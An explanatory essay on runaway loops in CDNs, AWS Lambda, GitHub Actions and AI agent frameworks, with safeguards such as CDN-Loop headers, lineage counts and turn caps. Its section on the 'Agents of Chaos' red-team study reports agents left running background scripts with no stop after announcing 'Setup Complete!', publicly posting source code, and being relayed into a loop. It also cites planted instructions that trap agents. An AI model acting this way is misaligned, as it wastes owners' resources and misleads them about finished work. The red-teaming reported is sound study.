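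When the researchers contacted the providers, Baidu replied that it had already seen a few real attacks that used loops. It had added a header to detect them, but had not foreseen that another provider could make the attack possible again. CDN77 said it would stop resetting Via. Chen and colleagues had listed Akamai as vulnerable to loops across several networks, but Akamai disagreed that it was at risk. In a statement published in CERT Coordination Center's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. Affected* (2016), it said it was confident that its existing counter-measures were adequate.

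### The CDN-Loop header

The web standard should already have prevented this, because it required proxies to add themselves to Via and said that they "SHOULD NOT" tamper with other organisations' entries. Sullivan's *Preventing Malicious Request Loops* attributes the attack to services that don't comply with web standards. Several providers told Chen and colleagues that everyone should simply follow the rule, and Cloudflare began building a loop check that used Via.

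But some web servers switch off certain features when a request contains Via, according to *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, 2019). A provider that wants its customers' sites to work well therefore has a reason to remove the field. Ludin and colleagues, who worked for Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare, instead defined a new header for detecting loops, CDN-Loop, and asked that nobody use it for anything else.

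Each CDN adds its own name to the CDN-Loop header of requests it forwards and checks for that name in requests it receives. A repeated name doesn't always mean a loop, because a request can pick up as many as four "Fastly" entries in normal use, depending on the customer's setup, according to Fastly's *CDN-Loop*. The proxy program Envoy therefore has a filter, described in its *CDN-Loop header*, that counts how often a name appears and returns an error if the count is too high.

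The main difference between CDN-Loop and Via is that a CDN that follows the standard can't let its customers change or delete CDN-Loop. Chen and colleagues had suggested protecting a header by giving it an encrypted name that changed with each request, so that a customer couldn't write a rule to delete it. This would fail at any provider that let customers list the headers to keep and deleted the rest. CDN-Loop has a fixed, public name, so every provider knows which header to protect.

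Unlike BGPsec, which requires signatures for routes, the standard doesn't require any. A reviewer on a standards mailing list asked about attackers who might strip the header from requests travelling between networks, but suspected that such attackers could almost as easily send more requests. Nottingham replied that CDNs' connections to the servers behind them were increasingly encrypted, and that the standard was aimed at customers who set up a loop, by accident or on purpose. Without signatures, anyone can add a false entry to a request. Ludin and colleagues warn providers to make sure that attackers can't use such entries to deny service to others.

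CDN-Loop can't protect a provider that adopts it alone. If Cloudflare and Fastly both add their names but a third network in the loop lets its customer delete the header, neither will find its name when the request returns. Ludin and colleagues say that such a network can still be used to attack all CDNs, including those that follow the standard.

A loop header stays on a request only if everyone who could remove it is required to leave it there. Router owners have their own reason to leave a packet's hop limit alone, because a loop would fill their links. A CDN customer who deletes a loop header doesn't own the servers that the loop keeps busy, so the provider has to forbid it. The provider has some reason to, since the loop also runs through its own servers. Cloudflare's *Preventing Request Loops Using CDN-Loop* (2019) points out that a large attack of this kind would affect all of a CDN's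 customers. But no outside body forces a provider to adopt the rule.

It is unclear how many providers follow the CDN-Loop specification. Fastly says that other providers also add the header, but no survey published since 2019 appears to repeat the 2016 tests. D'Arienzo and Gracco (2023), in *A Survey on CDN Vulnerability to DoS Attacks*, still write that CDNs lack an effective check on customers' forwarding settings, but their account of loops largely restates the earlier research. Counting the providers that add CDN-Loop would not show whether loops are prevented, because an attacker needs only one provider that removes it. A better test would be to set up a customer rule at each provider that deletes the header, send a request containing another network's entry, and check whether the entry is still there when the provider forwards the request.

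## Cloud functions and code-repository workflows that trigger themselves

When a loop stays on one company's platform, that company can refuse to run the next step, whereas a content delivery network can't stop other networks from changing or removing its loop header. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, counts repeats and stops a chain after about 16. GitHub, which hosts software projects, blocks most repeats from the start.

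AWS Lambda runs short programs, called functions, in response to events. Suppose a function shrinks photographs, and Lambda runs it whenever a file arrives in a certain storage folder, or bucket. If the function saves the smaller picture in the same bucket, Lambda treats it as a new file and runs the function again, which saves another. AWS's *Process Amazon S3 event notifications with Lambda* warns customers about this loop, which resembles the Usenet program that kept responding to its own posts.

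Lambda also runs more copies of a function as traffic grows, so a loop can get expensive quickly. Cui (2019), in *AWS Lambda*, recalls several people who set off such loops by accident and soon received sizable bills. In one case, the function wrote a modified file back to the bucket the file came from.

### Keeping the output from triggering the function

The simplest remedy is to save the output in a second bucket. AWS suggests three other designs for customers who need to keep everything in one bucket.

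In the first, Lambda runs the function only for files whose names begin with "original/", and the function saves its output under other names. In the second, the uploader adds a hidden mark to each photograph, and the function exits at once if the mark is missing. This is the reverse of an automation marker, which labels the machine's output. A photograph that loses its mark goes unprocessed, whereas an automatic email that loses its label can start a loop.

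The third design is a duplicate check. One function writes each file's name into a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database, and a second function processes the file only if the name is new. The names expire at midnight, so a corrected photograph uploaded under the same name on the same day is ignored.

### A count for each function

Lambda now also has a loop check that doesn't depend on the customer's design. AWS introduced it in July 2023 for loops that pass through its message queues and notification service (AWS, 2023). The check would not have caught the photograph loop until October 2024, when AWS extended it to storage buckets (AWS, 2024). It has been on by default in all of AWS's commercial regions since 31 August 2026 (AWS, 2026).

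The count travels in a tracing header, a line of data that engineers otherwise use to follow a request from one service to another. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, by Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, gives an example header that ends in "Lineage=43e12f0f:5". The code 43e12f0f identifies the function, and the 5 means it has run five times in this chain. When the function saves a file or sends a message, AWS's software library copies the header onto the request. The storage or queue service passes it on with the event that starts the next run.

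As of November 2026, AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* gives the limit as about 16 runs of a function in one chain. Lambda then blocks the next run. Other events can still start the function because they belong to different chains.

The example header counts runs of a particular function, so it works more like a path record than a plain hop limit. If twenty different functions ran one after another, each would have a count of only 1, but a hop limit of 16 would stop the chain even though it contains no loop.

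Like a hop limit, though, the check caps only the length of each chain of runs. If the function saves each photograph in two sizes, both files start new runs, and each run continues the count separately. One upload can then cause 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^15 = 65,535 runs before Lambda stops every branch. A customer can limit how many copies of the function run at once, but that only spreads the runs over a longer time.

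### What happens to the stopped event

In an example from Puthran and colleagues, a function takes orders from one queue and should put the processed orders in another, but a wrong setting makes it put them back in the first. After about 16 runs, Lambda returns an error and the order stays in the queue. Lambda retries and rejects the order until it exceeds the queue's limit on failed deliveries. If the customer has set up a dead-letter queue, which holds messages that could not be processed, the order then moves there.

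When a function receives several messages in one batch, Lambda refuses them all if the highest count among them is over the limit. An ordinary order can therefore get stuck along with a looping one.

When no queue is involved, a program that called the function directly gets an error. For events such as file uploads, Lambda sends the stopped event to a dead-letter queue or another destination the customer has chosen. A badly chosen destination can restart the function and create a second loop. Lambda stops that loop too, unless the customer has switched the check off.

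Stopping one chain doesn't correct the setting that caused it, so each new photograph starts another. If a thousand photographs an hour arrive in the misconfigured bucket, the function runs about 16,000 times an hour. AWS says its email and dashboard notices can take up to three and a half hours, by which time the function would have run 56,000 times instead of 3,500. A count of refused runs appears immediately, though, and customers can set an alarm on it. AWS advises customers to set the limit on simultaneous copies of the function to zero while they look for the mistake.

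Some customers build loops on purpose. They can choose "Allow recursive loops" for an individual function, and Lambda then neither stops that function's loops nor reports a count of refused runs. Ngai and Murari explain in *AWS Lambda introduces recursive loop detection APIs* that until August 2024, customers had to ask AWS Support to turn off loop detection, which Support could do only for a whole account.

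### Services that lose the lineage

Ngai and Murari state that Lambda detects a loop only if every service in it supports the check. In November 2026, the services that supported it were Lambda, AWS's storage, queue and notification services, and part of EventBridge, which routes events between programs. AWS says DynamoDB doesn't support it.

Suppose function A writes a record to a DynamoDB table, the new record starts function B, and B sends a message that starts A again. The count keeps rising only if the header passes through the table. In *Propagate AWS X-Ray tracing header to the Lambda*, Grzybek tried to pass the header between functions this way and found it impossible. Each cycle therefore looks like the start of a new chain, and the loop can continue indefinitely.

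If a router doesn't lower a packet's hop limit, the number stays in the packet and the next router can still use it. In the DynamoDB loop, the count is lost, so the services that support the check have no earlier count to add to.

The gap also affects AWS's own table design for photographs. If the function gave each output a new name, the table would treat every output as a new file and filter none of them out. Lambda wouldn't detect the resulting loop either, because the loop passes through DynamoDB.

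The customer's software can also lose the count, which AWS relies on to decide when to refuse to run a function. Functions need a recent enough version of AWS's library, and the version AWS supplies with some programming languages may be too old. In the code AWS publishes for Rust, the library reads the header from the function's environment and adds it to each outgoing request, unless the request already has one. A programmer who contacts the storage service without the library has to write code to copy the header.

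### GitHub's built-in token

Programmers on GitHub store a project's files in a repository and upload, or push, changes called commits. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, in response to events such as a push. If a workflow that runs on every push also pushes a commit, it can trigger itself again. In *How not to write an CI/CD build pipeline* (2020), spaghettiwews describes starting such a loop, leaving to do other things, and ending up with more than 200 commits in 45 minutes.

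GitHub's rate limit would not have stopped the loop. The limit is 1,500 triggering events per repository in ten seconds, about 2,000 times the loop's rate.

GitHub's main safeguard depends on the credential that a workflow uses. At the start of each job, GitHub creates a token, GITHUB_TOKEN, that lets the job act on its own repository and expires when the job ends. Events that a workflow causes with this token normally start no new workflow. The token is in effect an automation marker, and one that GitHub issues itself, so a programmer can't forget to add it as with an email label. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, as of August 2026, gives these rules:

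| What a workflow does with the built-in token | Does it start another workflow? |
|---|---|
| Pushes a commit or adds a label | No |
| Opens, updates or reopens a pull request, a proposal to merge changes | Only after someone with write access approves |
| Sends a dispatch event, an explicit request to start a workflow | Yes |

Until June 2026, a pull request from GitHub's own automation account couldn't start the project's tests, and people sometimes risked merging untested changes by accident, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). The tests can now run once a person approves them, and because each round needs approval, a loop can't continue unattended.

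A workflow can also start when another one finishes. GitHub limits these chains to three levels after the first workflow. In an example from GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, workflows A to F are set to run in order, but only A to D run, even though none of them repeats.

Retrying an old run doesn't require a new event, so retries need a separate limit. GitHub introduced a limit of 50 reruns in April 2026 (*Actions workflows are limited to 50 reruns*) because some automations were retrying a workflow hundreds of times and adding to the load on GitHub's system.

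### Why users choose another credential

A workflow can instead push a commit with a user's personal access token. GitHub then treats the push like any other by that user and starts the workflows that respond to pushes. Nothing in the event connects it to the workflow that caused it, so there is no count to check either.

leogr, a GitHub user, discovered this by chance and built a demonstration that restarted itself until its author stopped it. A reply on GitHub's forum explained that a personal token "avoids this check" and that this was by design.

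Many users need a personal token for ordinary work. The built-in token can't reach other repositories, and commits pushed with it don't update a website GitHub publishes from the repository. On a project's own machines, a job may run past the 24 hours for which GitHub can renew the token. Other users want one workflow to start another. In GitHub's example, one workflow labels each new issue (a bug report or request) "triage", and another should respond to the label.

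GitHub's *Triggering CI*, part of its guide to running AI agents in workflows, describes how to test an agent's changes automatically. After the agent opens a pull request, the system uses a second token to push an empty commit, which starts the tests as if a person had pushed it. The second token needs fewer permissions for this than it would for creating the whole pull request. But if one of the workflows started by the commit makes the agent update the same pull request, the system can push another empty commit and repeat the cycle.

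Users of personal tokens can guard against this with filters, which work much like the file names in AWS's first design. A workflow that ignores changes in the "docs" folder can usually write there without triggering itself, but GitHub runs it anyway if a push contains more than 1,000 commits or if comparing the files takes too long.

### One dispatch per run

Dispatch events start workflows even when sent with the built-in token, so GitHub needed another way to limit AI agents that send them. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a default maximum of one dispatch and one assignment of work to another agent per run. Without a limit, according to the guide, a workflow could start three agents, each of which starts three more.

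A maximum of one dispatch per run prevents this growth, but two workflows that dispatch each other once per run would continue forever without exceeding it. GitHub also adds a five-second pause between dispatches, which has no effect when a run sends only one. A developer can end such a chain by requiring a person's approval or by setting a time after which the workflow no longer runs.

### Counting repeats or banning them

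The following table compares Lambda's count with GitHub's built-in token under default settings, assuming that each run causes one event and that workflows trigger each other by pushing commits.

| Task | Runs on Lambda | Runs on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental endless loop | About 16 | 1 |
| An intended loop of 10 rounds | 10 | 1 |
| An intended loop of 20 rounds | About 16 | 1 |
| Six different programs in a row | 6 | 1 |

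GitHub's ban means accidental loops do less harm than under Lambda's limit, but it also blocks more legitimate work. It blocks that work the first time anyone tries it, while Lambda's limit can stay hidden for months. For example, a function that processes one page of a document per run and sends itself the rest will pass every test with ten-page documents, then fail the first time a customer submits one with thirty pages.

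To override the count on Lambda, a customer has to deliberately select a setting that mentions recursive loops. On GitHub, anyone who can add another credential to a workflow can lift the ban on starting further workflows, and may do so only to get some tests to run. It would be better to keep a count even when the credential changes, so that users could start further workflows without permitting endless loops.

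Both companies can let customers override these safeguards because the customer usually pays for the loop, unlike the customer of a content delivery network. GitHub is stricter about re-runs because they were burdening its own system, and only its support staff can raise the re-run limit.

Neither AWS nor GitHub can follow a loop that leaves its platform. Suppose a GitHub workflow uploads a file to an AWS bucket, the file starts a Lambda function, and the function uses a personal token to push a commit that starts the workflow again. The loop continues even though both companies' safeguards are working as designed, because each new file reaches Lambda with no record of the earlier runs, and each push appears to GitHub to come from a person.

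## Two AI agents that replied to each other for nine days

AWS's and GitHub's safeguards deal with programs that react to fixed events, such as a new file or a push. AI agents can also trigger each other by exchanging messages, and in February 2026 researchers tried to make two agents do this. The web version of their paper, *Agents of Chaos*, reports that the exchange lasted about an hour, on 8 February, and that the agents ended it themselves. The first version reported that the agents had replied to each other for at least nine days, which the researchers have since corrected.

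### Agents with their own machines

The six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, tools, a scheduler and files that serve as long-term memory. Each agent had a virtual machine that stayed on around the clock. The agent could run any command there and edit any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. It also had an email account and could post on Discord, a group chat service, where its owner and other people could write to it. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks looking for ways to make the agents fail.

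Most of what the agents did began with a message from a person, but OpenClaw can also start an agent without one. A heartbeat runs the agent every 30 minutes by default, with instructions to follow the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed code word, which OpenClaw discards instead of posting. A cron job runs the agent at scheduled times.

Ash and Flux, the two agents in the loop experiments, had the same owner and ran on the same language model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

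### A false alarm

The experiments grew out of an accident. Some agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, so their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out later that a user had been stepping in every few messages and getting them to write more.

That exchange would probably have died out if left alone. If each message from the user led to three from the agents before they fell silent, the total of four messages would correspond to a multiplication factor of 0.75. An exchange with that factor soon ends, but it can look endless if someone keeps restarting it. The owner could have checked by asking everyone to stay out of the conversation for a while and seeing if the messages continued.

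The idea interested the researchers, so they tried to produce a real loop. They made four attempts, all through Discord, and each time someone other than the agents' owner made the request.

### Three attempts without a lasting exchange

The first request was to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, HEARTBEAT.md, which a scheduled job had updated. It checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and stopped. The request included a stopping condition but didn't specify how long the files had to stay unchanged, so Ash had to choose a cut-off, and it chose a sensible one.

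The second request was designed to trap Ash in a loop. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into HEARTBEAT.md and then monitor that file, so every check would change the file it was checking. The photograph function on AWS loops for a similar reason, since its output counts as new input. Ash avoided looping by starting two shell scripts, small programs that run without the language model, one to update the file and one to monitor it. It ran both in the background and announced "Setup Complete!", although neither script had a stopping condition.

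The researcher then asked what would happen if someone made the same request for ten files. Ash correctly listed wasted resources, scripts competing for the same files, and the difficulty of shutting everything down later. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. A limit on the agent's messages or steps would not have helped, because the agent had already finished its task and the scripts kept running outside it.

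For the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their recent projects. Discord labels every message with the sender's user ID. Flux saw its own ID on its earlier messages in the channel but treated them as coming from a second copy of itself. It suggested that the two might be "forked from identical workspace state" and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash wrote an accurate diagnosis of the mix-up but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

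ARMM, the Usenet program that cancelled its own cancellations, had failed in a similar way in 1993. As with ARMM, the remedy is for the agent to ignore its own posts, but the surrounding software should identify them by comparing user IDs, because a model is less reliable. In another test, Ash correctly used Discord's user IDs to recognise a person who had changed their display name to the owner's. Flux, with the same model and the same kind of information, failed to do so.

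### The relay

In the fourth attempt, which didn't depend on any confusion, the researcher told Ash and Flux to act as relays. Each was to answer every post from the other with its own view and a follow-up question. The researcher started them off with a question about how agents coordinate.

Under this rule, every reply is also a new message, so it triggers the rule again. Each message causes exactly one more (a multiplication factor of 1), and the instruction has no stopping condition. The follow-up question gives the agents a second reason to continue, because an agent that lost track of the relay rule would still find an unanswered question in the channel.

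Without being asked, the agents then designed a protocol for coordinating agents. They turned it into a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. Flux also set up a cron job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. To someone reading the exchange, this would have looked like two colleagues making progress, and a program that looks for repeated text might have found nothing wrong.

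### From nine days to one hour

The paper's first version and its corrected version disagree about how long this lasted and how it ended.

| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | At least nine days | About one hour |
| Text processed | About 60,000 tokens | No total |
| Who ended it | The owner | The agents, by stopping their relay cron jobs |

The first version also described the exchange inconsistently, as still going on in one place and as ended by the owner in another. When the researchers built their website, they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the text of the paper and the logs of five agents. According to the home page of *Agents of Chaos*, one of the researchers directed Claude Code for about eight hours while it compared the text with the logs and built the site. The site also has a page for proposed corrections to *Agents of Chaos*, each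 with evidence from the logs. The one-hour figure is the better supported of the two figures, and readers can check it in the relay logs, which the case study links to.

The mistake may have come from counting to the end of the study. The relay began on 8 February, and the home page lists the study's end date as 17 February, nine days later.

The loop was very slow, according to the original figures. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so 60,000 tokens over nine days is roughly 6,700 tokens, or 5,000 words, a day. If a typical message had 200 tokens, the agents would have posted about 33 messages a day, or one every 43 minutes. At that pace, they would not have triggered a rate guard that allowed ten messages an hour.

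If the agents instead used all 60,000 tokens in the single hour, they used 1,000 a minute, which is 216 times as fast. With messages of the same length, they would have posted one every 12 seconds, and the same rate guard would have stopped them after two minutes. Without a total for the corrected exchange, its real speed is unclear.

The total of 60,000 tokens probably left out much of what the models processed. OpenClaw adds the agent's instruction files to the model's input at every turn. If those files came to only 2,000 tokens, 33 turns a day would add 66,000 input tokens daily, more than the first version reported for all nine days. Estimates of a loop's token use based on message length will therefore be too low.

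### One pair of agents, acting on request

The relay was a single run with two agents that shared a model and an owner, and the agents did what the researcher had told them to do. It can't show how often agents get into such exchanges without being told to, which the researchers did not set out to measure. They argue that one counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. That is true, but the vulnerability this run demonstrates is that agents will follow an instruction that has no stopping point.

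Other agents have kept talking without an instruction of this kind. Evan Ratliff's agents discussed hiking until their credits ran out, and the two agents in Anthropic's shop chatted through the night. Those accounts are closer to ordinary use but contain less detail about what set off each message. By contrast, two of the researchers' agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, exchanged several messages about how to download research papers and stopped once Mira's problem was solved. They had a different model from the nine-day pair and a task that could be completed, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the task made them stop.

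The damage was also small. An hour of conversation used up some of the owner's computing budget. In another case study, by contrast, ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each disabled an agent's email server. The endless background processes from the second attempt are arguably more worrying than the relay, because nobody sees them in the chat.

The researchers also used OpenClaw in a setting that its makers advise against. The makers wrote their security guidance for a personal assistant with one trusted operator, and they warn that the program does not protect hostile users of the same agent from each other. Another version of the guidance also allows for a team whose members trust one another, including in group chats. The researchers acknowledge not following these recommendations.

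On a properly separated system, a stranger could not have started the relay by telling Ash and Flux to answer each other at their owner's expense. But the instruction would have worked the same way if the owner had given it, and an owner might well ask two agents to discuss a problem and keep each other informed.

### Why the agents kept replying

Some loops begin with how language models generate text. A model predicts each piece of text from the text before it, so a phrase that has appeared several times can become more likely to appear again. *Agents of Chaos* cites research on these self-reinforcing loops and notes that many newer models have overcome them in their original form. Models that reason at length before answering can still go in circles, for example by avoiding a correct step that is harder than the alternatives.

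The paper also cites Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges in seven programs for running groups of agents. It cites Zhang and colleagues too, who planted malicious instructions in material that agents read and drove them into endless loops of actions in more than 80 per cent of attempts. These results help to explain agents that repeat themselves, but they explain less about Ash and Flux, which moved on from the opening question to new work.

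The agents' habit of asking people for instructions may be more relevant. To the researchers' surprise, the agents rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue a goal by themselves, even when told to act independently. They usually went back to their owners for detailed instructions. When an agent asks a person a question, the work pauses until that person has time to answer, but another agent can answer at once and may ask a question in return. The relay instruction required this kind of exchange, but the same habit could keep an ordinary conversation between agents going.

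Instructions that seem complete to a person can also lack a stopping condition. One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same emails again and again. A human assistant would have assumed that one answer was enough. The owner took several days to get the instruction right, first asking the agent to devise its own way of tracking what it had answered and eventually restricting it to unread messages. Like AgentMail's "replied" mark, the final rule prevents duplicate answers but not reply loops.

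An agent may have no way to stop replying even after it has said it will. In another case study, a researcher complained that Ash had named people in a public post without their consent, and kept up the pressure until Ash agreed to leave the Discord server. Only an administrator could remove it, so Ash stayed. It wrote "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied again whenever someone new addressed it. It couldn't filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, and each announcement that it had finished added another message to the exchange. The researchers concluded that even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail here unless it had an explicit way to opt out.

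Ash and Flux could end the relay by deleting the cron jobs it ran on, but an agent can't delete a message that someone else sends it. OpenClaw already let an agent finish a heartbeat turn without posting anything, and it has since added limits on messages between agents.

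## Turn caps inside agent programs

An AI agent can run endlessly without exchanging messages with anyone else, because it works on each task in a loop. The program around the agent sends the language model the task and a list of tools, such as a web search. If the model calls the search tool, the program runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may then call another tool. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool.

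The model therefore decides when the work is finished, and a turn cap overrides that decision. The program counts the model calls and ends the run at a fixed maximum, regardless of the model's output. Unlike Ratliff's limit of one or two messages, the cap works even if the model ignores its instructions, because ordinary code does the counting.

### What the common caps count

Developers can get both the cycle and the cap from a framework, a library of ready-made code for building agents. In OpenAI's framework, the Agents SDK, the cap is a setting called max_turns. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one model call plus any tool calls it leads to. *Running agents*, OpenAI's guide to the JavaScript version, gives a default of ten turns. The Python version has the same default, but developers have been able to disable the cap since release 0.16.0.

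A model can also hand its task to another agent. According to OpenAI's Python guide, *Running agents*, the program then switches agents and continues the same cycle. Two agents that keep handing a task back and forth use up one shared count, just as two routers lower the same packet's hop limit. A message from a separate agent still starts a new count, as it would have for Ratliff's agents.

In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, developers lay out a program as steps connected by arrows. Its recursion_limit caps the number of steps in a run. In an example from LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, steps *a* and *b* lead to each other, so the program runs until it reaches the limit. LangChain's *recursion_limit*, a reference page for the company's core library, gives a default of 25.

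These steps don't correspond to messages or model calls, which confuses developers choosing a limit. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50. Another member worked out from the source code that each model call counts as one step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many tools run in that round. The run therefore had about 34 steps.

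By this count, a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls in a simple agent, and a limit of 25 allows 12. Some add-ons also run as separate steps that count toward the limit. If a developer adds one before and one after every model call, a limit of 50 allows only 12 model calls instead of 25.

Neither cap limits the number of tool calls, and those calls are often how an agent affects the outside world. An agent that sends four emails per turn can send 40 within OpenAI's default. LangChain offers a separate cap on tool calls. OpenAI's release 0.16.0 added a limit on how many of a program's own tools run at once, but like Max-Breadth in internet calls, it doesn't limit the total number of calls.

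Other frameworks have similar settings. *When Agents Do Not Stop* lists max_iter in CrewAI and max_turns in AutoGen, which is often used for conversations among several agents. Developers using AutoGen can also end a conversation by checking each message for a sign that the agents have finished, but this works only if an agent eventually writes a message that passes the check.

### A search for loops without an effective cap

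*When Agents Do Not Stop* examines whether developers use these caps properly. It covers 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, with about 33 million lines of code in total. Each project had at least one star (a user's bookmark), and tutorials and the frameworks themselves were excluded.

The researchers' program, IAL-Scan, examines code without running it. It turns each project into a graph of loops, model calls, tool calls and growing message lists, with arrows showing what can lead to what. Some arrows come from a framework's settings, because a developer can create a loop in LangGraph without writing an ordinary programming loop. IAL-Scan looks for closed paths that reach a costly action or keep adding to stored data, and checks whether a limit covers them.

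This produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, narrowed these to 74 findings, and two of the researchers reviewed them by hand. They confirmed 68 findings in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 per cent. A finding counted as confirmed if the output of a model or tool could keep the loop going and no firm limit covered it. The review did not establish that any of these loops had kept running in actual use.

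| Pattern | Confirmed findings | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error, without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls, without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Chats among several agents, without a turn cap | 14 | 13 |
| Workflows that lead back to themselves, without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the program, without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

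The 14 chats are reply loops inside a single program. They should be easier to stop than a loop between two companies' agents, because one developer controls the code that relays every message and can count the messages there.

In 26 of the 68 findings, the researchers listed an exit controlled by the model as one of the causes. They don't count such an exit as a limit, because the model may never take it.

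### A loop hidden inside a model call

One of the confirmed loops is in a project called bisheng, in a component that connects the program to Moonshot's models. The rest of the program uses this component as if it were the model itself, sending it a conversation and waiting for an answer. The component works as follows:

1. It sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads the model's reason for ending its output, which may be that it wants to use a tool.
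3. If the model wants a web search, the component adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. If the reason in step 2 was a tool request, the component returns to step 1. Otherwise, it returns the answer.

If the model requests a search every time, the component runs indefinitely and the conversation gets longer with each pass. When the model requests any other tool, the component leaves step 3 early but stays in the loop, and it calls the model again without adding a response to that request.

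A turn cap elsewhere in the program would not stop this. If an agent with a cap of ten calls the component, the agent's program counts one model call and then waits for an answer that never comes. The count stays at one while the component calls the model hundreds of times.

LangGraph's step limit has the same weakness. If a developer writes a loop inside one step, LangGraph counts the step once, however many times the loop repeats. The default limit therefore doesn't protect every program built with LangGraph.

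### The cap must cover the path that repeats

A cap can also be inside the loop it needs to stop. Suppose an agent with a cap of ten turns writes a report, and a second program checks the report and runs the agent again if the report fails. Each run starts a new count, so no run exceeds ten turns, but the agent can keep writing reports forever if none ever passes.

This cap does not cover the feedback path, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* says a limit must. A limit meets that requirement if it applies to whatever decides whether the loop continues, or to a larger part of the program that contains the loop. In the report example, the developer has to limit the number of attempts. With at most five attempts of ten turns each, the agent can make no more than 50 model calls.

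A developer can easily leave out this outer limit, as happened in a project called LiteRAG. Its planner asks a model for a plan and tries again if the program can't read the answer or rejects the plan. It ignores the reading errors, so it keeps sending requests until one succeeds, even if the model fails in the same way every time.

Retries can also become more expensive as they continue. When the model returns an empty answer, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. Each of these retries adds only a few words, but a retry that adds tool results can add much more.

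Suppose a conversation starts at 2,000 tokens and each call adds 500. Ten calls process 42,500 tokens in total, while a hundred process 2,675,000, about 63 times as many. Before any discount for repeated input, a developer who raises a turn cap may therefore increase the maximum cost by a much larger factor than the cap itself. The researchers recommend limiting the size of the message history as well as the number of turns.

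They also recommend that frameworks apply a default budget wherever a loop can form and pass it along the whole path. A framework could then warn a developer about an uncovered loop before the program runs. This would be more reliable than an optional setting on each agent, because a developer who forgets one may well forget the others.

### What the scan can't show

The precision of 91.9 per cent is the share of reported loops that turned out to be real, and it doesn't measure how common such loops are. The 47 affected projects are about 0.7 per cent of those scanned, but the scan will have missed some. The researchers found seven more failures when they ran two other AI-based searches on the 264 projects with candidates, but they didn't run those searches on the other 6,285 projects.

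The precision also varies from run to run, because a language model filters the candidates. In two repeat runs, the filter kept 73 and 70 candidates, of which 64 and 60 were real, so the precision fell to about 88 and 86 per cent. All six false alarms in the main run were loops with a limit that IAL-Scan had failed to recognise, such as a default of three iterations.

LangGraph and AutoGen account for 45 of the 68 confirmed findings, and OpenAI's framework accounts for four. The difference may only reflect how many of the scanned projects use each framework, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's is safer.

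IAL-Scan can't detect conversations that make no progress, and the researchers excluded them from the study. If two agents can exchange at most a thousand messages, their conversation passes the test even if they have nothing useful to say after the fifth. The scan would also have missed the relay between Ash and Flux, because it searches code and the rule that kept them replying was in a Discord message.

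### Nested caps and shared budgets

Caps on individual agents multiply when agents start other agents. Suppose a managing agent may make ten model calls, and each call starts a research agent with its own cap of ten. Each call by a research agent starts a search agent, also capped at ten. The managing agent can then make 10 calls, the research agents 100 and the search agents 1,000, for a total of 1,110 calls without any agent exceeding its cap.

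The total grows in the same way as the number of messages under a hop limit, with a fan-out of ten in this case. If each model call can start three agents instead of one, the fan-out rises to 30 and the search agents can make 9,000 calls.

A shared budget of 30 limits all the agents together to 30 model calls, because every call at any level subtracts one from the same number. Lowering each agent's cap instead is a poor substitute. A cap of three per agent would still allow 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 calls across three levels. A cap of two would allow only 14, but an agent with two calls can do little more than use a tool once and report the result.

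When agents share a budget of calls, some can use it up before others finish their work. Suppose the agents work one at a time and each search agent uses ten calls if it can. The managing agent makes one call, which starts a research agent. The research agent's first two calls start two search agents, which use 20 calls between them. Its third call starts another search agent, which uses the last six. Neither the research agent nor the managing agent then has a call left to read the results.

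The developer can prevent this by reserving a few calls for the higher levels, or by giving each branch a share, as Max-Breadth does for calls that fork. If two agents running at the same time both check the budget and find one call left, both may use it. The program therefore has to check and reduce the budget in one uninterrupted operation.

The company that provides the model can enforce a shared budget without help from the agent's program. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes hard monthly spending limits for a project or a whole organisation. When recorded spending reaches the limit, OpenAI rejects further requests. The limit also stops loops that the developer never noticed, including those inside a model component. However, one runaway agent can use up the month's budget and stop every other program on the same account.

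### The cost of a low cap

A low cap also stops agents that are making progress. Suppose an agent has to read twelve files before it answers. If it reads one file per turn, it needs thirteen turns and fails under OpenAI's default cap of ten. If it requests all twelve files at once, it needs only two. Whether a cap is too strict therefore depends on how the model goes about the task.

LangChain acknowledges that a complex program may reach the step limit without being stuck. On its troubleshooting page, it advises developers to look for an accidental loop if they didn't expect many steps, and otherwise to raise the limit. Its example value is 1,000, forty times the default in its core library. The higher limit is less useful because a stuck program can take forty times as many steps before it is stopped.

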